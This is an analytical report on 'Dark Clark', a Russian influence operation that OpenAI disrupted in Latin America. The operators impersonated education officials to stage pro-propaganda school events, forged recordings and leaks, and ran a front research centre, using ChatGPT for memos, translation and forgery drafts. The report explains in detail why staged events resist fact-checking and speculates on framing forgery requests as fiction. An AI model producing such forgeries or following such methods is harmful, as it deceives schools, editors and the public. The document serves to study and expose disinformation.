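# Dark Clark: impersonated officials, forged material and planted stories in a Russian influence operation in Latin America

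## What Dark Clark was and what OpenAI reported

Dark Clark is the name that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave to a Russian influence operation in Latin America. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators told a superior that they had posed as education officials to get schools to hold events useful as propaganda, and had then placed stories about those events in the press. They also forged documents and recordings, and appear to have run a research centre under an invented name. They used ChatGPT mainly to write up this work, which left OpenAI with a record of it.

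OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* made the case public on 8 October 2026. A false front is an organisation or person that an operation invents or secretly controls to hide the true source of a message. OpenAI described two such operations, Dark Clark from Russia and Bogus Bylines from Iran, and had already banned the accounts behind both. The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of a firm for hire and treated it as separate from Dark Clark.

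OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Most of them reached few people. It put Dark Clark in Category 5 on a six-step scale of reach, the first operation it had disrupted to reach that level.

### Targets, aims and the people behind the accounts

According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They also wanted to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

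The known cases divide roughly along those lines. In Peru the operators tried to make Ukraine look like an exporter of extremism. In Ecuador they spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. The Bolivian material, a fake recording about the water supply of La Paz released during anti-government protests in May 2026, had nothing to do with Ukraine. In Argentina the operators took credit for a false story about President Javier Milei and for graffiti against him, but their claims don't prove that they were responsible.

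OpenAI has not named the operators. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and appeared to work from Russia. OpenAI bars access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. Neither the language nor the VPN use alone would prove that they were in Russia, since millions of people elsewhere speak Russian and a VPN doesn't reveal a user's real location. The contents of the accounts also suggest a Russian operation. They included memos to an unnamed superior about campaigns against Ukraine and repeated questions about Politology, a Russian influence network that OpenAI suspects is linked to the operation.

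OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any Russian ministry or intelligence agency, as Johnson (2026) also notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. "Russian" therefore describes where the operators seem to have been and whose interests their work served, but does not yet identify who employed them.

Besides banning the accounts, OpenAI says it shared information on both operations with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which does not name the authorities or their countries. The ban closed the ChatGPT accounts, but the operators' email addresses, their press contacts and the research centre did not depend on ChatGPT.

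### The Social Research Center and "Mia Clark"

The operation is named after Mia Clark, the fictitious head of the Social Research Center (SRC). The SRC had staff, a payroll and publications. It presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region's countries.

Lautman writes that the operators used Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers interviewed experts and compiled reports. The operators drafted memos in ChatGPT about wage scales and whom to hire or dismiss. From these memos, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the SRC, rather than merely working for it or watching it.

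The inference that the operators controlled the centre is reasonable, although it rests on their own memos and they boasted about their achievements. Someone trying to impress a boss would be more likely to invent readers or headlines than a pay scale. OpenAI writes only that the operators "appear" to have controlled the centre, which is about as much as the memos support.

The employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Based on the evidence available to OpenAI, they did their research in good faith. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles that the centre had published, many of them containing original research, and Antoniuk reports that much of the output was the employees' own work rather than AI-generated text.

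Some press descriptions are misleading. NPR calls the SRC a "fake think tank", which is right about its ownership but wrong, or at least too strong, about its research. Johnson describes Clark as a "fake AI persona", but the other accounts mention only an invented identity, and people did the hiring and paying behind it.

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed accounts that promoted an earlier Russian front, the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a website registered in February 2025 and a claimed base in Israel. Many of the institute's articles were copies of real academic writing, some credited to the wrong people. Copying costs almost nothing, but anyone who searches for a sentence from a copied article may find the original. When a local researcher is paid to write an article, there is no original to find. The author is real, can answer questions about the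 work and does not know that there is anything to hide.

OpenAI called the SRC "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted. It compared the SRC with a Russian operation from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, that posed as an independent news outlet. That operation had links to the Internet Research Agency, the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation, which took part in efforts to influence the 2016 American election.

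The SRC's purpose is less clear. Relations between India and Latin America have no obvious bearing on Ukraine's reputation or on an Argentine election. Johnson describes the centre as a means of seeding propaganda in news reporting, but its 60-odd articles were written largely in good faith by people who thought they were doing research. The operators may have been building a respectable name to use later, or may have wanted the access to experts that a research body gets. Both are guesses, and the articles do not settle the question because honest research would suit either purpose.

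### Stepan Bandera

The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had written to schools in Peru from a fake address, posing as the Regional Directorate of Education in Lima. They said they had instructed the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a historical figure few Peruvian teachers would have had reason to know.

Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War, and Ukrainian nationalists admire him for it. Many others, especially Poles, hate him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Moscow has used his name for decades to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state.

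The Polish grievance centres on the Volhynia massacres of 1943 to 1945, in which the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) killed an estimated 100,000 Poles. According to a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, Poland recognises the killings as genocide, while some Ukrainians honour the UPA for resisting Soviet rule. In 2012 only 22% of Ukrainians viewed Bandera positively; by 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, 74% did. Most Ukrainians now associate his name with resistance to Moscow, while Polish readers associate it with a massacre. Detector Media, a Ukrainian group that monitors propaganda, finds the stereotype of Ukrainians as "Banderites" in anti-Ukrainian campaigns in Poland.

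The quarrel became diplomatic in 2026, when Ukraine gave a military unit a title honouring the UPA and the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, stripped President Volodymyr Zelensky of Poland's highest state honour. Kyiv Independent's *Fact check* described it as the worst crisis between the two neighbours in years and reported that a Russian-linked network of automated accounts was exploiting it by 22 June. *Escalating the Polish-Ukrainian dispute*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), judged that Russia had not engineered the dispute, but that it served Russia's goal of breaking up cooperation between Warsaw and Kyiv. The dispute gave Polish readers good reason to notice when a report appeared in Poland at the start of July that a school in Lima had held an event featuring Bandera.

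### Four levels of support

Statements about Dark Clark vary widely in what stands behind them. They fall into four levels of support, each with an example here:

1. Claimed by the operators: Peruvian schools followed the false instructions and sent back photographs of their events, according to the memos that Lautman describes.
2. Seen in account records, meaning the prompts and outputs that OpenAI could read: the operators had ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk reports.
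3. Matched by published material: the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that a school did hold an event of the kind the operators described, which NPR points out.
4. Confirmed by an authority or independent checker: the Bolivian government publicly denied the story in the La Paz water recording, as Johnson notes.

The first two are easy to confuse, because most of the operators' claims reached OpenAI through the account records. For example, OpenAI could see the operators draft internal reports telling their superior what they had done. There is no doubt that they wrote these reports, but there is only their word that the events described in them happened. They were writing for a boss and had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found them taking credit for events in which they had no part, and Bot Mutiny quotes its warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

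In most cases, OpenAI saw the operators describe campaigns carried out by other means, but did not see them use its models to make campaign material. The account records for those cases therefore contain only descriptions of the work.

Published material helps to check an operator's claims of success, but only to a point. An operator could read in a newspaper that a school had held an odd event about Ukraine and write it up as his own work, and his memo would match the newspaper. A match is stronger evidence if the account records show that the operators were working on the story before it appeared, or if the memo contains a true detail that the newspaper did not print.

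Denials and fact-checks can establish that a recording circulated and that its content was false, but they seldom establish who made it. The Bolivian government, for example, could say whether it planned a state of emergency, but it was in no position to know about ChatGPT accounts in Russia. A government is also not a neutral judge of rumours about itself, especially during street protests, so an independent fact-checker's finding is better evidence of whether an embarrassing story is true. Linking a forgery to Dark Clark also requires the account records, which only OpenAI can read. Outsiders have OpenAI's published description of those records and whatever they can check for themselves through schools, ministries and newspaper archives.

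## What the account records show about ChatGPT's part

Most of what OpenAI saw the operators do in ChatGPT was office work. Press accounts of its findings mention five kinds of task:

- writing internal reports to the operators' superior (the main use)
- translating and editing material
- drafting documents that the operators meant to pass off as leaks
- writing scripts for fake audio recordings
- looking up organisations, above all Politology

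Only the fake leaks and the audio scripts clearly served to deceive the public. If an internal report deceived anyone, it was the operators' boss. Translation and editing could serve either to deceive the public or to manage staff, since people who work in Russian need help with Spanish both to forge a letter and to direct employees in Latin America. Lautman mentions translation and editing but doesn't say how much of either the operators did.

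OpenAI describes a smaller role for ChatGPT than much of the coverage does. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. Yet Antoniuk opens with campaigns that "used ChatGPT to spread propaganda", and Johnson with operations that used it to create covert think tanks. The research centre's employees wrote much of its output themselves, and neither Bot Mutiny nor Lautman says that ChatGPT wrote the emails giving schools false orders, though a reader of the coverage could easily believe that it wrote both.

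The phrase "majority of cases" leaves a minority, which includes the fake leaks and the scripts. The phrase also covers only what OpenAI could see. Someone may have written the rest by hand, with another company's model, or in a ChatGPT account that OpenAI never connected to the group.

### What the internal reports are good for

The people running the operation described it in writing to an American company, even though it was covert. The most likely explanation is that their superior wanted reports, and a language model writes them quickly.

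Other operations have also used ChatGPT for internal documents. Antoniuk notes that the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines drafted internal reports in it. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called Sneer Review, which posted short comments on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook, used it for performance reviews, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In June 2026 CyberScoop reported that Chinese operators had used ChatGPT to edit work reports containing security details of their social media campaigns and their goals, including "establishing persistent and credible accounts".

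Such documents give investigators a view of the organisation and link events that look unrelated from outside. The Dark Clark memos on pay and hiring pointed to who ran the Social Research Center, which its articles would not have revealed. A recording about the water supply in La Paz and a school event in Lima have no visible author in common, but investigators can link them when an operator writes to his boss about both. NPR similarly describes the case as shedding light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

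Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator for such cases, had described a similar benefit in February 2025, in a case where a Chinese operation was translating long articles into Spanish and publishing them in Latin America. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that he told reporters his team could not have connected those articles with the operation's tweets without seeing how it used AI. The evidence in that case was better because the operators had used AI to do the campaign's own work, so OpenAI could compare its model's output with what appeared online. For much of Dark Clark, OpenAI had only the operators' statement that a campaign was theirs.

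### Taking credit

That statement was sometimes false, but it is hard to tell whether it was false for the Argentine claims. The operators took credit for an invented story that President Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations, so the operators may have been recording their own side's work or claiming someone else's.

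BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*, a Ukrainian news item of November 2026, also describes a fabricated story about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine and rumours that Bolivia would limit cash withdrawals from banks. It reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own.

This last detail calls for some caution because BlackSeaNews took its account from another outlet, GuildHall, which had taken it from a third, Secpost. The account also states as fact that Politology ran the campaign, which is more than OpenAI concluded. But the request is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. It would also help explain how OpenAI knew, since the account records would show an operator asking for a list of recent incidents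 and then putting one of them in a report.

An operator who read about the incident in a newspaper would have left a record of only the second step. The false claims OpenAI caught are therefore a minimum, and the account records can't show how many others there were.

This is why OpenAI warned about the operators' claims of impact. If their superior was also in Russia, he would have found it hard to check whether a school in Lima had held an assembly. ChatGPT didn't verify such claims either, because a model asked to polish a progress report works from whatever the user types in. It improves the wording of any exaggeration in the report, which is presumably what the operators wanted.

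Other people who describe covert work have reason to exaggerate too. In another Chinese case, which OpenAI called Peer Review, the users had ChatGPT write marketing material for a tool that monitors social media. They claimed that the tool had sent reports of protests to the Chinese security services. Axios attributed this claim to the tool's creators, who were trying to sell it.

The internal reports are good evidence of how the operators wanted their superior to see them, and fairly good evidence of routine matters such as pay. They are close to worthless as evidence of whether a campaign changed anybody's mind, unless outside sources support them.

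### Work that left no trace in ChatGPT

Account records can leave out much of an operation. From the chat records alone, the International Burke Institute, the earlier Russian front, would have looked like a campaign of social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the investigation began with AI-generated posts and led to a much broader operation. OpenAI's models had not generated the content of the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. By reading the website, investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked under the institute's expert profiles were copied from elsewhere online.

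Antoniuk reports that Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for forged audio recordings. Johnson writes that they "generated and spread" fake clips, which may suggest that AI produced the sound as well. The scripts are evidence of who prepared the words, but they don't show how the recordings were made, and the voices could have come from an actor or from another company's speech software.

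OpenAI also cannot see what the same people do with a competitor's product. The research group All Eyes on Wagner found in July 2026 that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, a rival assistant made by Anthropic, in connection with its work in the Central African Republic. Lautman, who describes the finding, adds that it did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark. Still, the finding suggests that a Russian influence network may use more than one chatbot at a time.

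The records also don't show what happened to a text after it left the chat. OpenAI can see that an operator asked for a fake leaked document and received one, but finding out whether he then rewrote it, sent it to a journalist or forgot about it requires other sources. Antoniuk writes that "some" of the fake documents and audio circulated online, but chat logs alone would not show which ones.

### Did ChatGPT refuse anything?

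Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny, Johnson and Lautman do not describe ChatGPT refusing any request from the Dark Clark operators. OpenAI has reported refusals in other cases. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users asking for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and the models refusing to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

The coverage of Dark Clark does not mention refusals, but that does not prove there were none. Still, most of the known requests would have given a model little reason to refuse. A demand for insults about a named person is plainly abusive, but a memo about wage scales looks ordinary whoever the employer is, and millions of people ask for translations every day.

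The fake leaks are harder to excuse, because such documents are meant to deceive. But ChatGPT's share of the blame depends heavily on what the operators told it the documents were for. A letter on a ministry's behalf could be a template or part of a novel, and a script for an angry official could be for a play. Without the wording of the prompts, it isn't possible to say whether ChatGPT fulfilled an obvious request for a forgery or one that looked harmless. In either case, OpenAI's remedy was to ban the accounts after seeing the wider pattern of use.

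### What AI added

In a passage that Antoniuk quotes, OpenAI judges that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and says that the operators used AI "to make some of the workflows easier".

BlackSeaNews attributes to OpenAI the stronger view that AI created no fundamentally new methods of attack but considerably improved the scale, the speed and how natural the language sounded. In both versions the methods were old, but the versions differ on how much AI improved them. On that point, a direct quotation deserves more weight than a paraphrase that has passed through two other outlets.

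OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it has a commercial reason to describe the product's contribution to Russian propaganda as small. Still, what is known of the work supports that description. People impersonated officials, forged letters and hired others under false names before chatbots existed, and a human assistant with good Spanish could have done most of the tasks that the operators gave ChatGPT.

The strongest argument that ChatGPT made a larger contribution concerns language. A forged order from a Peruvian education office has to read as if a Peruvian official wrote it, and the operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian. The front organisation employed people in Latin America, but they believed they were doing honest research, so the operators could hardly have asked them to check the grammar of a forged government letter. A chatbot could do that job without the operators having to reveal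 the secret to a human translator.

Darren Linvill, a co-director of a media forensics centre at Clemson University, gave NPR a similar assessment of the Iranian case. He said AI had helped those operators write language that "looked and felt and read authentic", so much so that legitimate outlets published it. Bot Mutiny reports his remark, which concerned long English articles that the operators refined with ChatGPT and then pitched to editors. The remark is good evidence that AI can help foreign writers persuade editors to publish their work, but it applies less directly to Dark Clark, where OpenAI mostly did not see the operators using ChatGPT to make the campaign material.

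The claim about scale is weaker. Dark Clark's known forgeries are few, and people wrote much of what it published in quantity, the centre's 60-odd articles. Sneer Review is a better example of AI being used for scale. Its operators generated both posts and replies to them, so that it looked as if people were joining in. Michigan Public reports that they had ChatGPT write critical comments about a Taiwanese game and then a long article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash. The Iranians also generated batches of comments, in English and Persian, but few people liked or answered them.

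There is less evidence about how much ChatGPT sped up the work, and BlackSeaNews gives no figures. ChatGPT can draft a report faster than most people can, so if reports were the main use, the operators saved most of their time on reporting. They may have used that time to run more campaigns, or they may just have written longer reports for their superior.

Nimmo made a similar distinction between producing material and getting it to an audience in 2024, when OpenAI described its earlier cases. None of those operations relied on AI alone, and he spoke of "mixing the two", human and generated content. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he accepted that AI increased the volume of material and improved translation, but thought it did not solve the main problem, distribution, because somebody still had to put the content in front of people in a way that seemed credible. Dark Clark tried to do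 this by using the credibility of education offices, newspapers and a research centre, which depended more on email addresses and salaries than on generated text.

### Experiments on AI-written propaganda

Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues (2024) measured some of these effects elsewhere, in a survey experiment with 8,221 Americans reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write new articles arguing for the same claims. They then asked participants whether they agreed with each claim.

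Of those who had read no article on the subject, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles therefore had most of the effect of the human-written ones. The remaining gap shrank when a person fluent in English improved the prompts or discarded the poorer articles, and under some conditions it disappeared.

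GPT-3 is now a very old model, and current ones write far better, so the result suggests that persuasive text stopped being scarce some years ago. It gives little indication of how many people would otherwise have seen the articles, because the participants read them as part of a survey and gave their opinions straight afterwards.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that presented itself as an American news outlet and began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. After adopting the model, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers also surveyed people about articles from both periods and found the AI-assisted ones no less persuasive.

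This comparison cannot completely separate the effect of the software from other changes at the time. The war in Gaza, for example, began the following month and would have affected the range of subjects on almost any news site. But the survey result makes it hard to argue that the site's propaganda got worse as its output grew.

DC Weekly needed a steady supply of articles to look like a newspaper, and a language model makes that kind of work easier. Dark Clark depended instead on a school principal obeying an impostor's email, or an editor accepting an impostor's story. Neither experiment tested whether AI makes people more likely to be deceived in this way.

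## False official orders to schools in Peru and Ecuador

Dark Clark's operators said they had got schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine by emailing them a false order from the education authorities. Schools in Ecuador reportedly received a similar order, to hold an oath of loyalty to the country's president and an American security contractor. The evidence for the Peruvian order is good, because Lima's education authorities warned schools about it in July 2026. The evidence that the operators were behind the Ecuadorian order is much weaker. It is not known how many schools in either country obeyed.

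### The order in Lima

The operators claimed to have written to schools as Lima's Regional Directorate of Education. Peruvian officials had described the same deception eleven weeks before OpenAI published anything about it, which supports the claim.

In *Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR* (2026), a circular of 20 July, UGEL 06 told the heads of public and private schools in one part of the capital that an order attributed to the directorate was false. UGEL 06 is a local education office under the directorate, which belongs to the education ministry. The false order had made it compulsory to hold an educational activity for the "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity", supposedly in coordination with the Ukrainian embassy in Peru.

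An authority has therefore confirmed that a false order existed, which is the strongest of the four levels of support. The directorate is the right authority to ask because it knows which orders it has issued.

Bot Mutiny and Lautman write about emails, but in the circular UGEL 06 warned schools about a formal document with an official-looking reference number. The operators probably attached a forged circular to their emails, so they would have had to imitate the directorate's paperwork as well as its email address.

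UGEL 06 could establish that the order was false, but the link to Dark Clark comes from the account records. The strength of that link depends on when the operators wrote their internal report, which neither Bot Mutiny nor Lautman dates. The Lima newspaper La Razón covered one of the events on 26 June in *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026), crediting the embassy without mentioning the directorate. Before the July warning, few people besides the sender, the schools and the investigating officials would have known that a false order in the directorate's name lay behind the event. If the operators reported the order to their superior before the warning, they almost certainly sent it, but if they reported it later, they could have learned of it from the warning.

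Some details come only from BlackSeaNews, at third hand. It reports that schools received the order on 21 May, that the events were to last 10 to 15 minutes and honour three Ukrainian political figures, and that the deception came to light two months later. Other sources support parts of this account. La Razón's article names three figures, UGEL 06 gives the same name for the national day, and its warning came exactly 60 days after 21 May. The account seems to have stayed fairly accurate after passing through two other outlets, at least for Peru. However, no better source confirms the exact date or the length of the events.

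### The pretext

The national day may be real, although BlackSeaNews calls it invented. In its warning, UGEL 06 wrote of a "supposed" order and "presumed" coordination with the embassy, but it used no such qualifier for the day itself. Education officials would be among the first to notice a commemoration missing from their own calendar, so their wording is weak evidence that the operators attached a false activity to a real day.

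The United Nations also marks the World Day for Cultural Diversity for Dialogue and Development every 21 May, the date on which schools reportedly received the order. Since both the theme and the date match, the operators probably borrowed from the UN day, either directly or through a Peruvian day modelled on it. This is an inference, because neither BlackSeaNews nor UGEL 06 mentions the UN, and it depends on the unconfirmed date.

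A school that received the order on 21 May and wanted to mark the day would also have had only a few hours to print portraits and prepare its teachers. Perhaps the emails went out earlier, and one of the retellings confused their date with that of the commemoration. Or the schools may have held their events late. La Razón published its article five weeks afterwards and did not say when the event had taken place.

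### The event at Romeo Luna Victoria

La Razón identifies only one school, Romeo Luna Victoria, in Lima's San Borja district. The newspaper reported that the school displayed portraits of Stepan Bandera, Symon Petliura and President Volodymyr Zelensky, and that teachers explained to pupils what each had contributed to Ukrainian history. Petliura led a short-lived independent Ukraine after the First World War, and soldiers nominally under his command murdered Jews in pogroms.

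A teacher in Lima could easily have taken the three men for national leaders whom any embassy might promote. Many Polish or Jewish readers would see Zelensky, the current president, beside two men whose movements they associate with massacres. His portrait made the event more useful as propaganda because it suggested that today's Ukrainian government sees itself as the heir of the other two.

La Razón relied on social media posts but presented the embassy's support as fact. Citing posts it attributed to the organisers, it also reported that the embassy had supplied teaching materials disputing that Ukrainian insurgents were responsible for the Volhynia massacre. If the coordination with the embassy was false, like the order, the embassy did not supply the materials. The operators may have sent them, or they may have existed only in the posts. They would also have been difficult to cover in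 a quarter of an hour.

Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026), published by the Polish foundation Info Ops Polska, names the same school and the same three figures. It cites Peruvian press reports for these details, so it is not independent confirmation. Published material therefore supports the event at Romeo Luna Victoria, but no authority has confirmed it. The false order very likely caused the event, since the city, embassy and subject match, but a copy of the email from the school's inbox would be better evidence.

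Lautman says only that "some" schools complied, based on the operators' own reports. One school is named, and the number of others is unknown.

The operators also claimed that the schools had sent them photographs, which is plausible. La Razón illustrated its article with a picture whose file name indicates that somebody saved it from WhatsApp on the afternoon of 25 June, the day before publication. The file name does not show who took or sent the picture, and a teacher or parent could have done both.

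### The embassy's inquiry and the July warning

According to BlackSeaNews, the deception became known only after the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. The warning is well documented. UGEL 06 passed on a memorandum from the directorate, and this type of memorandum is meant for several recipients, so other local offices in Lima presumably got it too.

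The third-hand account is the only evidence of the embassy's inquiry, but it is plausible. The embassy had a stronger motive than anyone else in Peru to ask who had organised the event, because a newspaper had just said that the embassy honoured Bandera in a school. UGEL 06 issued its circular 24 days after La Razón's article, which would have left enough time for the embassy to write to the ministry and the ministry to check its files.

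UGEL 06 announced "preventive and corrective" measures in the subject line of its circular. "Corrective" may mean that officials knew some schools had already held the event, or it may just be standard official language.

The story had already spread abroad when UGEL 06 sent its circular. Disinfo Digest dates the first Polish article it discusses to 2 July, 18 days earlier.

The way the order reached schools may help to explain the delay. The genuine warning went from the directorate through the local office to the principals, but the operators said they had emailed the schools themselves. A local office that never received the order could not have recognised it as false, and the principals had no obvious reason to ask about an activity they had just been told was compulsory.

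### The oath in Ecuador

In Ecuador, according to BlackSeaNews, a forged order told schools to organise a ceremonial oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater. Some schools held the ceremonies, which caused a scandal in the regional media. The education minister, Gilda Alcívar, condemned the affair on 16 June 2026.

Prince is controversial because guards from his company, Blackwater, shot dead unarmed civilians in Baghdad in 2007. In 2025 Noboa announced an alliance with him against Ecuador's criminal gangs. If pupils had to swear loyalty to both men, the president would look like an autocrat who relies on foreign mercenaries. The order had nothing to do with Ukraine, which fits the operators' interest in domestic politics.

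The absurd-sounding order called for a familiar kind of ceremony, since Ecuadorian pupils swear an oath to the national flag in their last year of school. A principal who received it would have known how to organise the oath, and might have attributed the choice of names to politics in the capital.

BlackSeaNews does not give the names or number of the schools that complied. It also does not date the order, so it is unclear how quickly the minister reacted. Her denunciation gives the case official support, but a minister might also have disowned a real order from an overzealous official, because it would have embarrassed the government just as much. The email address the order was sent from would be better evidence of forgery.

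The link between the Ecuadorian order and Dark Clark is weaker still. Lautman and Bot Mutiny describe false orders to schools only in Peru. BlackSeaNews attributes the oath to the operation, but it also made a stronger claim about Politology than OpenAI did. The Ecuadorian press had reported the story by mid-June, so the operators could have read about it and claimed it as their own work, as they did with other events.

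The operators were probably responsible for both cases. Each involved a forged order from an education authority and a short ceremony that would embarrass a political figure, and they occurred in neighbouring countries within a few weeks of each other. Two unrelated groups are unlikely to have thought of this independently, although one could have copied the other. The Ecuadorian case still needs confirmation from OpenAI's own text or from the Ecuadorian ministry.

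### Why schools obeyed

School principals often receive official instructions, and following them is usually sensible. UGEL 06 (2025) lists a circular numbered 253, which suggests that the office had sent out a couple of hundred others that year. Its July 2026 warning was only number 18, so the office may have changed its numbering since.

The 2025 circular also shows that an outside partner would not have looked suspicious. It concerned a Stanford University doctoral student who was planning a study of inclusive education and a possible partnership with the directorate. If an American university can reach Lima's schools through official channels, an embassy offering them a cultural activity is hardly surprising, especially for a day of cultural diversity.

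The order also required very little. Even a suspicious principal could find it quicker to hold the 10 to 15 minute event than to spend half an hour trying to reach the directorate. Ignoring a compulsory order might bring a reprimand, and obeying it seemed to carry no risk to someone who did not know who Bandera was. The principal would have had a much better reason to call the directorate if the order had demanded money or pupils' records.

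Principals had a way to check official documents. A genuine circular from UGEL 05 (2025), another of Lima's local offices, carries a notice that it is digitally signed, with the address of a government website where readers can verify who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since. But a busy school has little reason to do this for a routine circular. The false order's reference number, at least as UGEL 06 quoted it, had fewer digits than the numbers on the genuine circulars, but probably few principals would have noticed.

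The deception resembles a common fraud in which criminals pose as a company's chief executive and tell an accountant to make an urgent payment. Both rely on an employee's habit of obeying. But the company soon finds that money is missing and calls the police, while a school that has shown its pupils three portraits has lost nothing it would notice, so it has no reason to complain. That may be why someone outside the school system had to raise the alarm in Peru.

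The operators also did not need many schools to obey. If they wrote to a hundred schools and only one complied, that school could still supply an event, photographs and witnesses. That is enough for a newspaper to publish an article, without mentioning the schools that ignored the order.

### Why a staged event is hard to debunk

The operators could have tried to get the same story into the press with a fabricated photograph of Peruvian pupils beneath a portrait of Bandera. That would have been less work, and they would not have needed anyone's cooperation. But a fact-checker would have had several ways to expose it, most of which fail against a real event held on false orders:

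| Check | Fabricated photograph | Photograph of a staged event |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the file | May reveal editing or signs of AI generation | Finds nothing wrong, because the photograph is authentic |
| Searching for earlier copies | May turn up the original picture | Finds no original with different content |
| Calling the school | The school says that no such event took place | The school confirms the event |
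| Asking the embassy | The embassy denies it | The embassy denies it, but the school contradicts the denial |

Putting the false attribution into the order itself made the method very effective, because the people the operators deceived would repeat it in good faith. A teacher at a deceived school could honestly tell a reporter that the event had happened and that the embassy had helped to organise it. A reporter who checked the story by visiting the school and interviewing the staff might therefore come away more convinced of it than one who did not.

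The embassy would have struggled to correct this. Its denial would sound like an excuse from an institution caught honouring Bandera, and photographs and witnesses would seem to contradict it. To settle the matter, someone had to ask who had ordered the event, not just whether it took place. Only the directorate could answer that with authority, and a reporter would have no reason to call it unless the school mentioned the order.

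Even a good correction of the Peruvian story is awkward to write. A fabricated photograph is easier to correct, because a fact-checker can call it fake in a headline and most readers will understand. The Peruvian correction has to concede that pupils saw the portraits and that teachers praised the men in them before it explains that the order behind these events was forged. Readers who remember only part of it will remember what happened in the schools, which suits the operators.

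The Ecuadorian order shows that the false cause of an event can be discovered quickly. An oath to a foreign security contractor was strange enough to attract attention, and it embarrassed the president, whose government runs the education ministry. The Peruvian order embarrassed a foreign embassy, and few people in Lima would have found the portraits strange. An operation that uses this method has to choose between an event dull enough for schools to accept and one scandalous enough for newspapers to report, but Bandera's portrait suited both purposes because it meant little to people in Lima and a great deal to people in Warsaw.

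The method also has a weakness that fabricated pictures lack, because the operators had to send their forgery to the people they wanted to deceive. Every school that received the order could keep a copy, along with the sender's address and the date, and a single principal who called the directorate could have exposed the scheme before any event took place. The directorate can check its register of outgoing documents to see whether it sent an order, whereas experts may argue for weeks over whether a photograph is fabricated.

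## Forged documents, audio and video in Ecuador and Bolivia

The school events in Peru did take place, but OpenAI also linked Dark Clark to entirely false material in Ecuador and Bolivia: a video about recruitment for the war in Ukraine, recordings of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians, and a recording of a water-company employee warning of a cut-off in La Paz. Johnson gives the fullest account of this material, although it has gaps, especially about the consul.

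| | Recruitment video | Consul recordings | Water recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Ecuador | Ecuador | Bolivia |
| Supposed source | Probably the television channel Teleamazonas | Ukraine's consul in Ecuador | An employee of the state water company |
| False claim | The government uses shell companies to recruit Ecuadorians to fight for Ukraine | The consul insulted Ecuadorians | The government is about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz |
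| Channel | TikTok | Not known | Not known |
| Date | March 2026 or earlier | Not known | May 2026 |
| Who refuted it | Lupa Media, a fact-checking outlet | Not known | The Bolivian government |

### The recruitment video

Lupa Media, based in Ecuador, reported on the TikTok video in March 2026. Its makers claimed that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens for the war against Russia through shell companies, which do no real business and can hide who is behind a deal.

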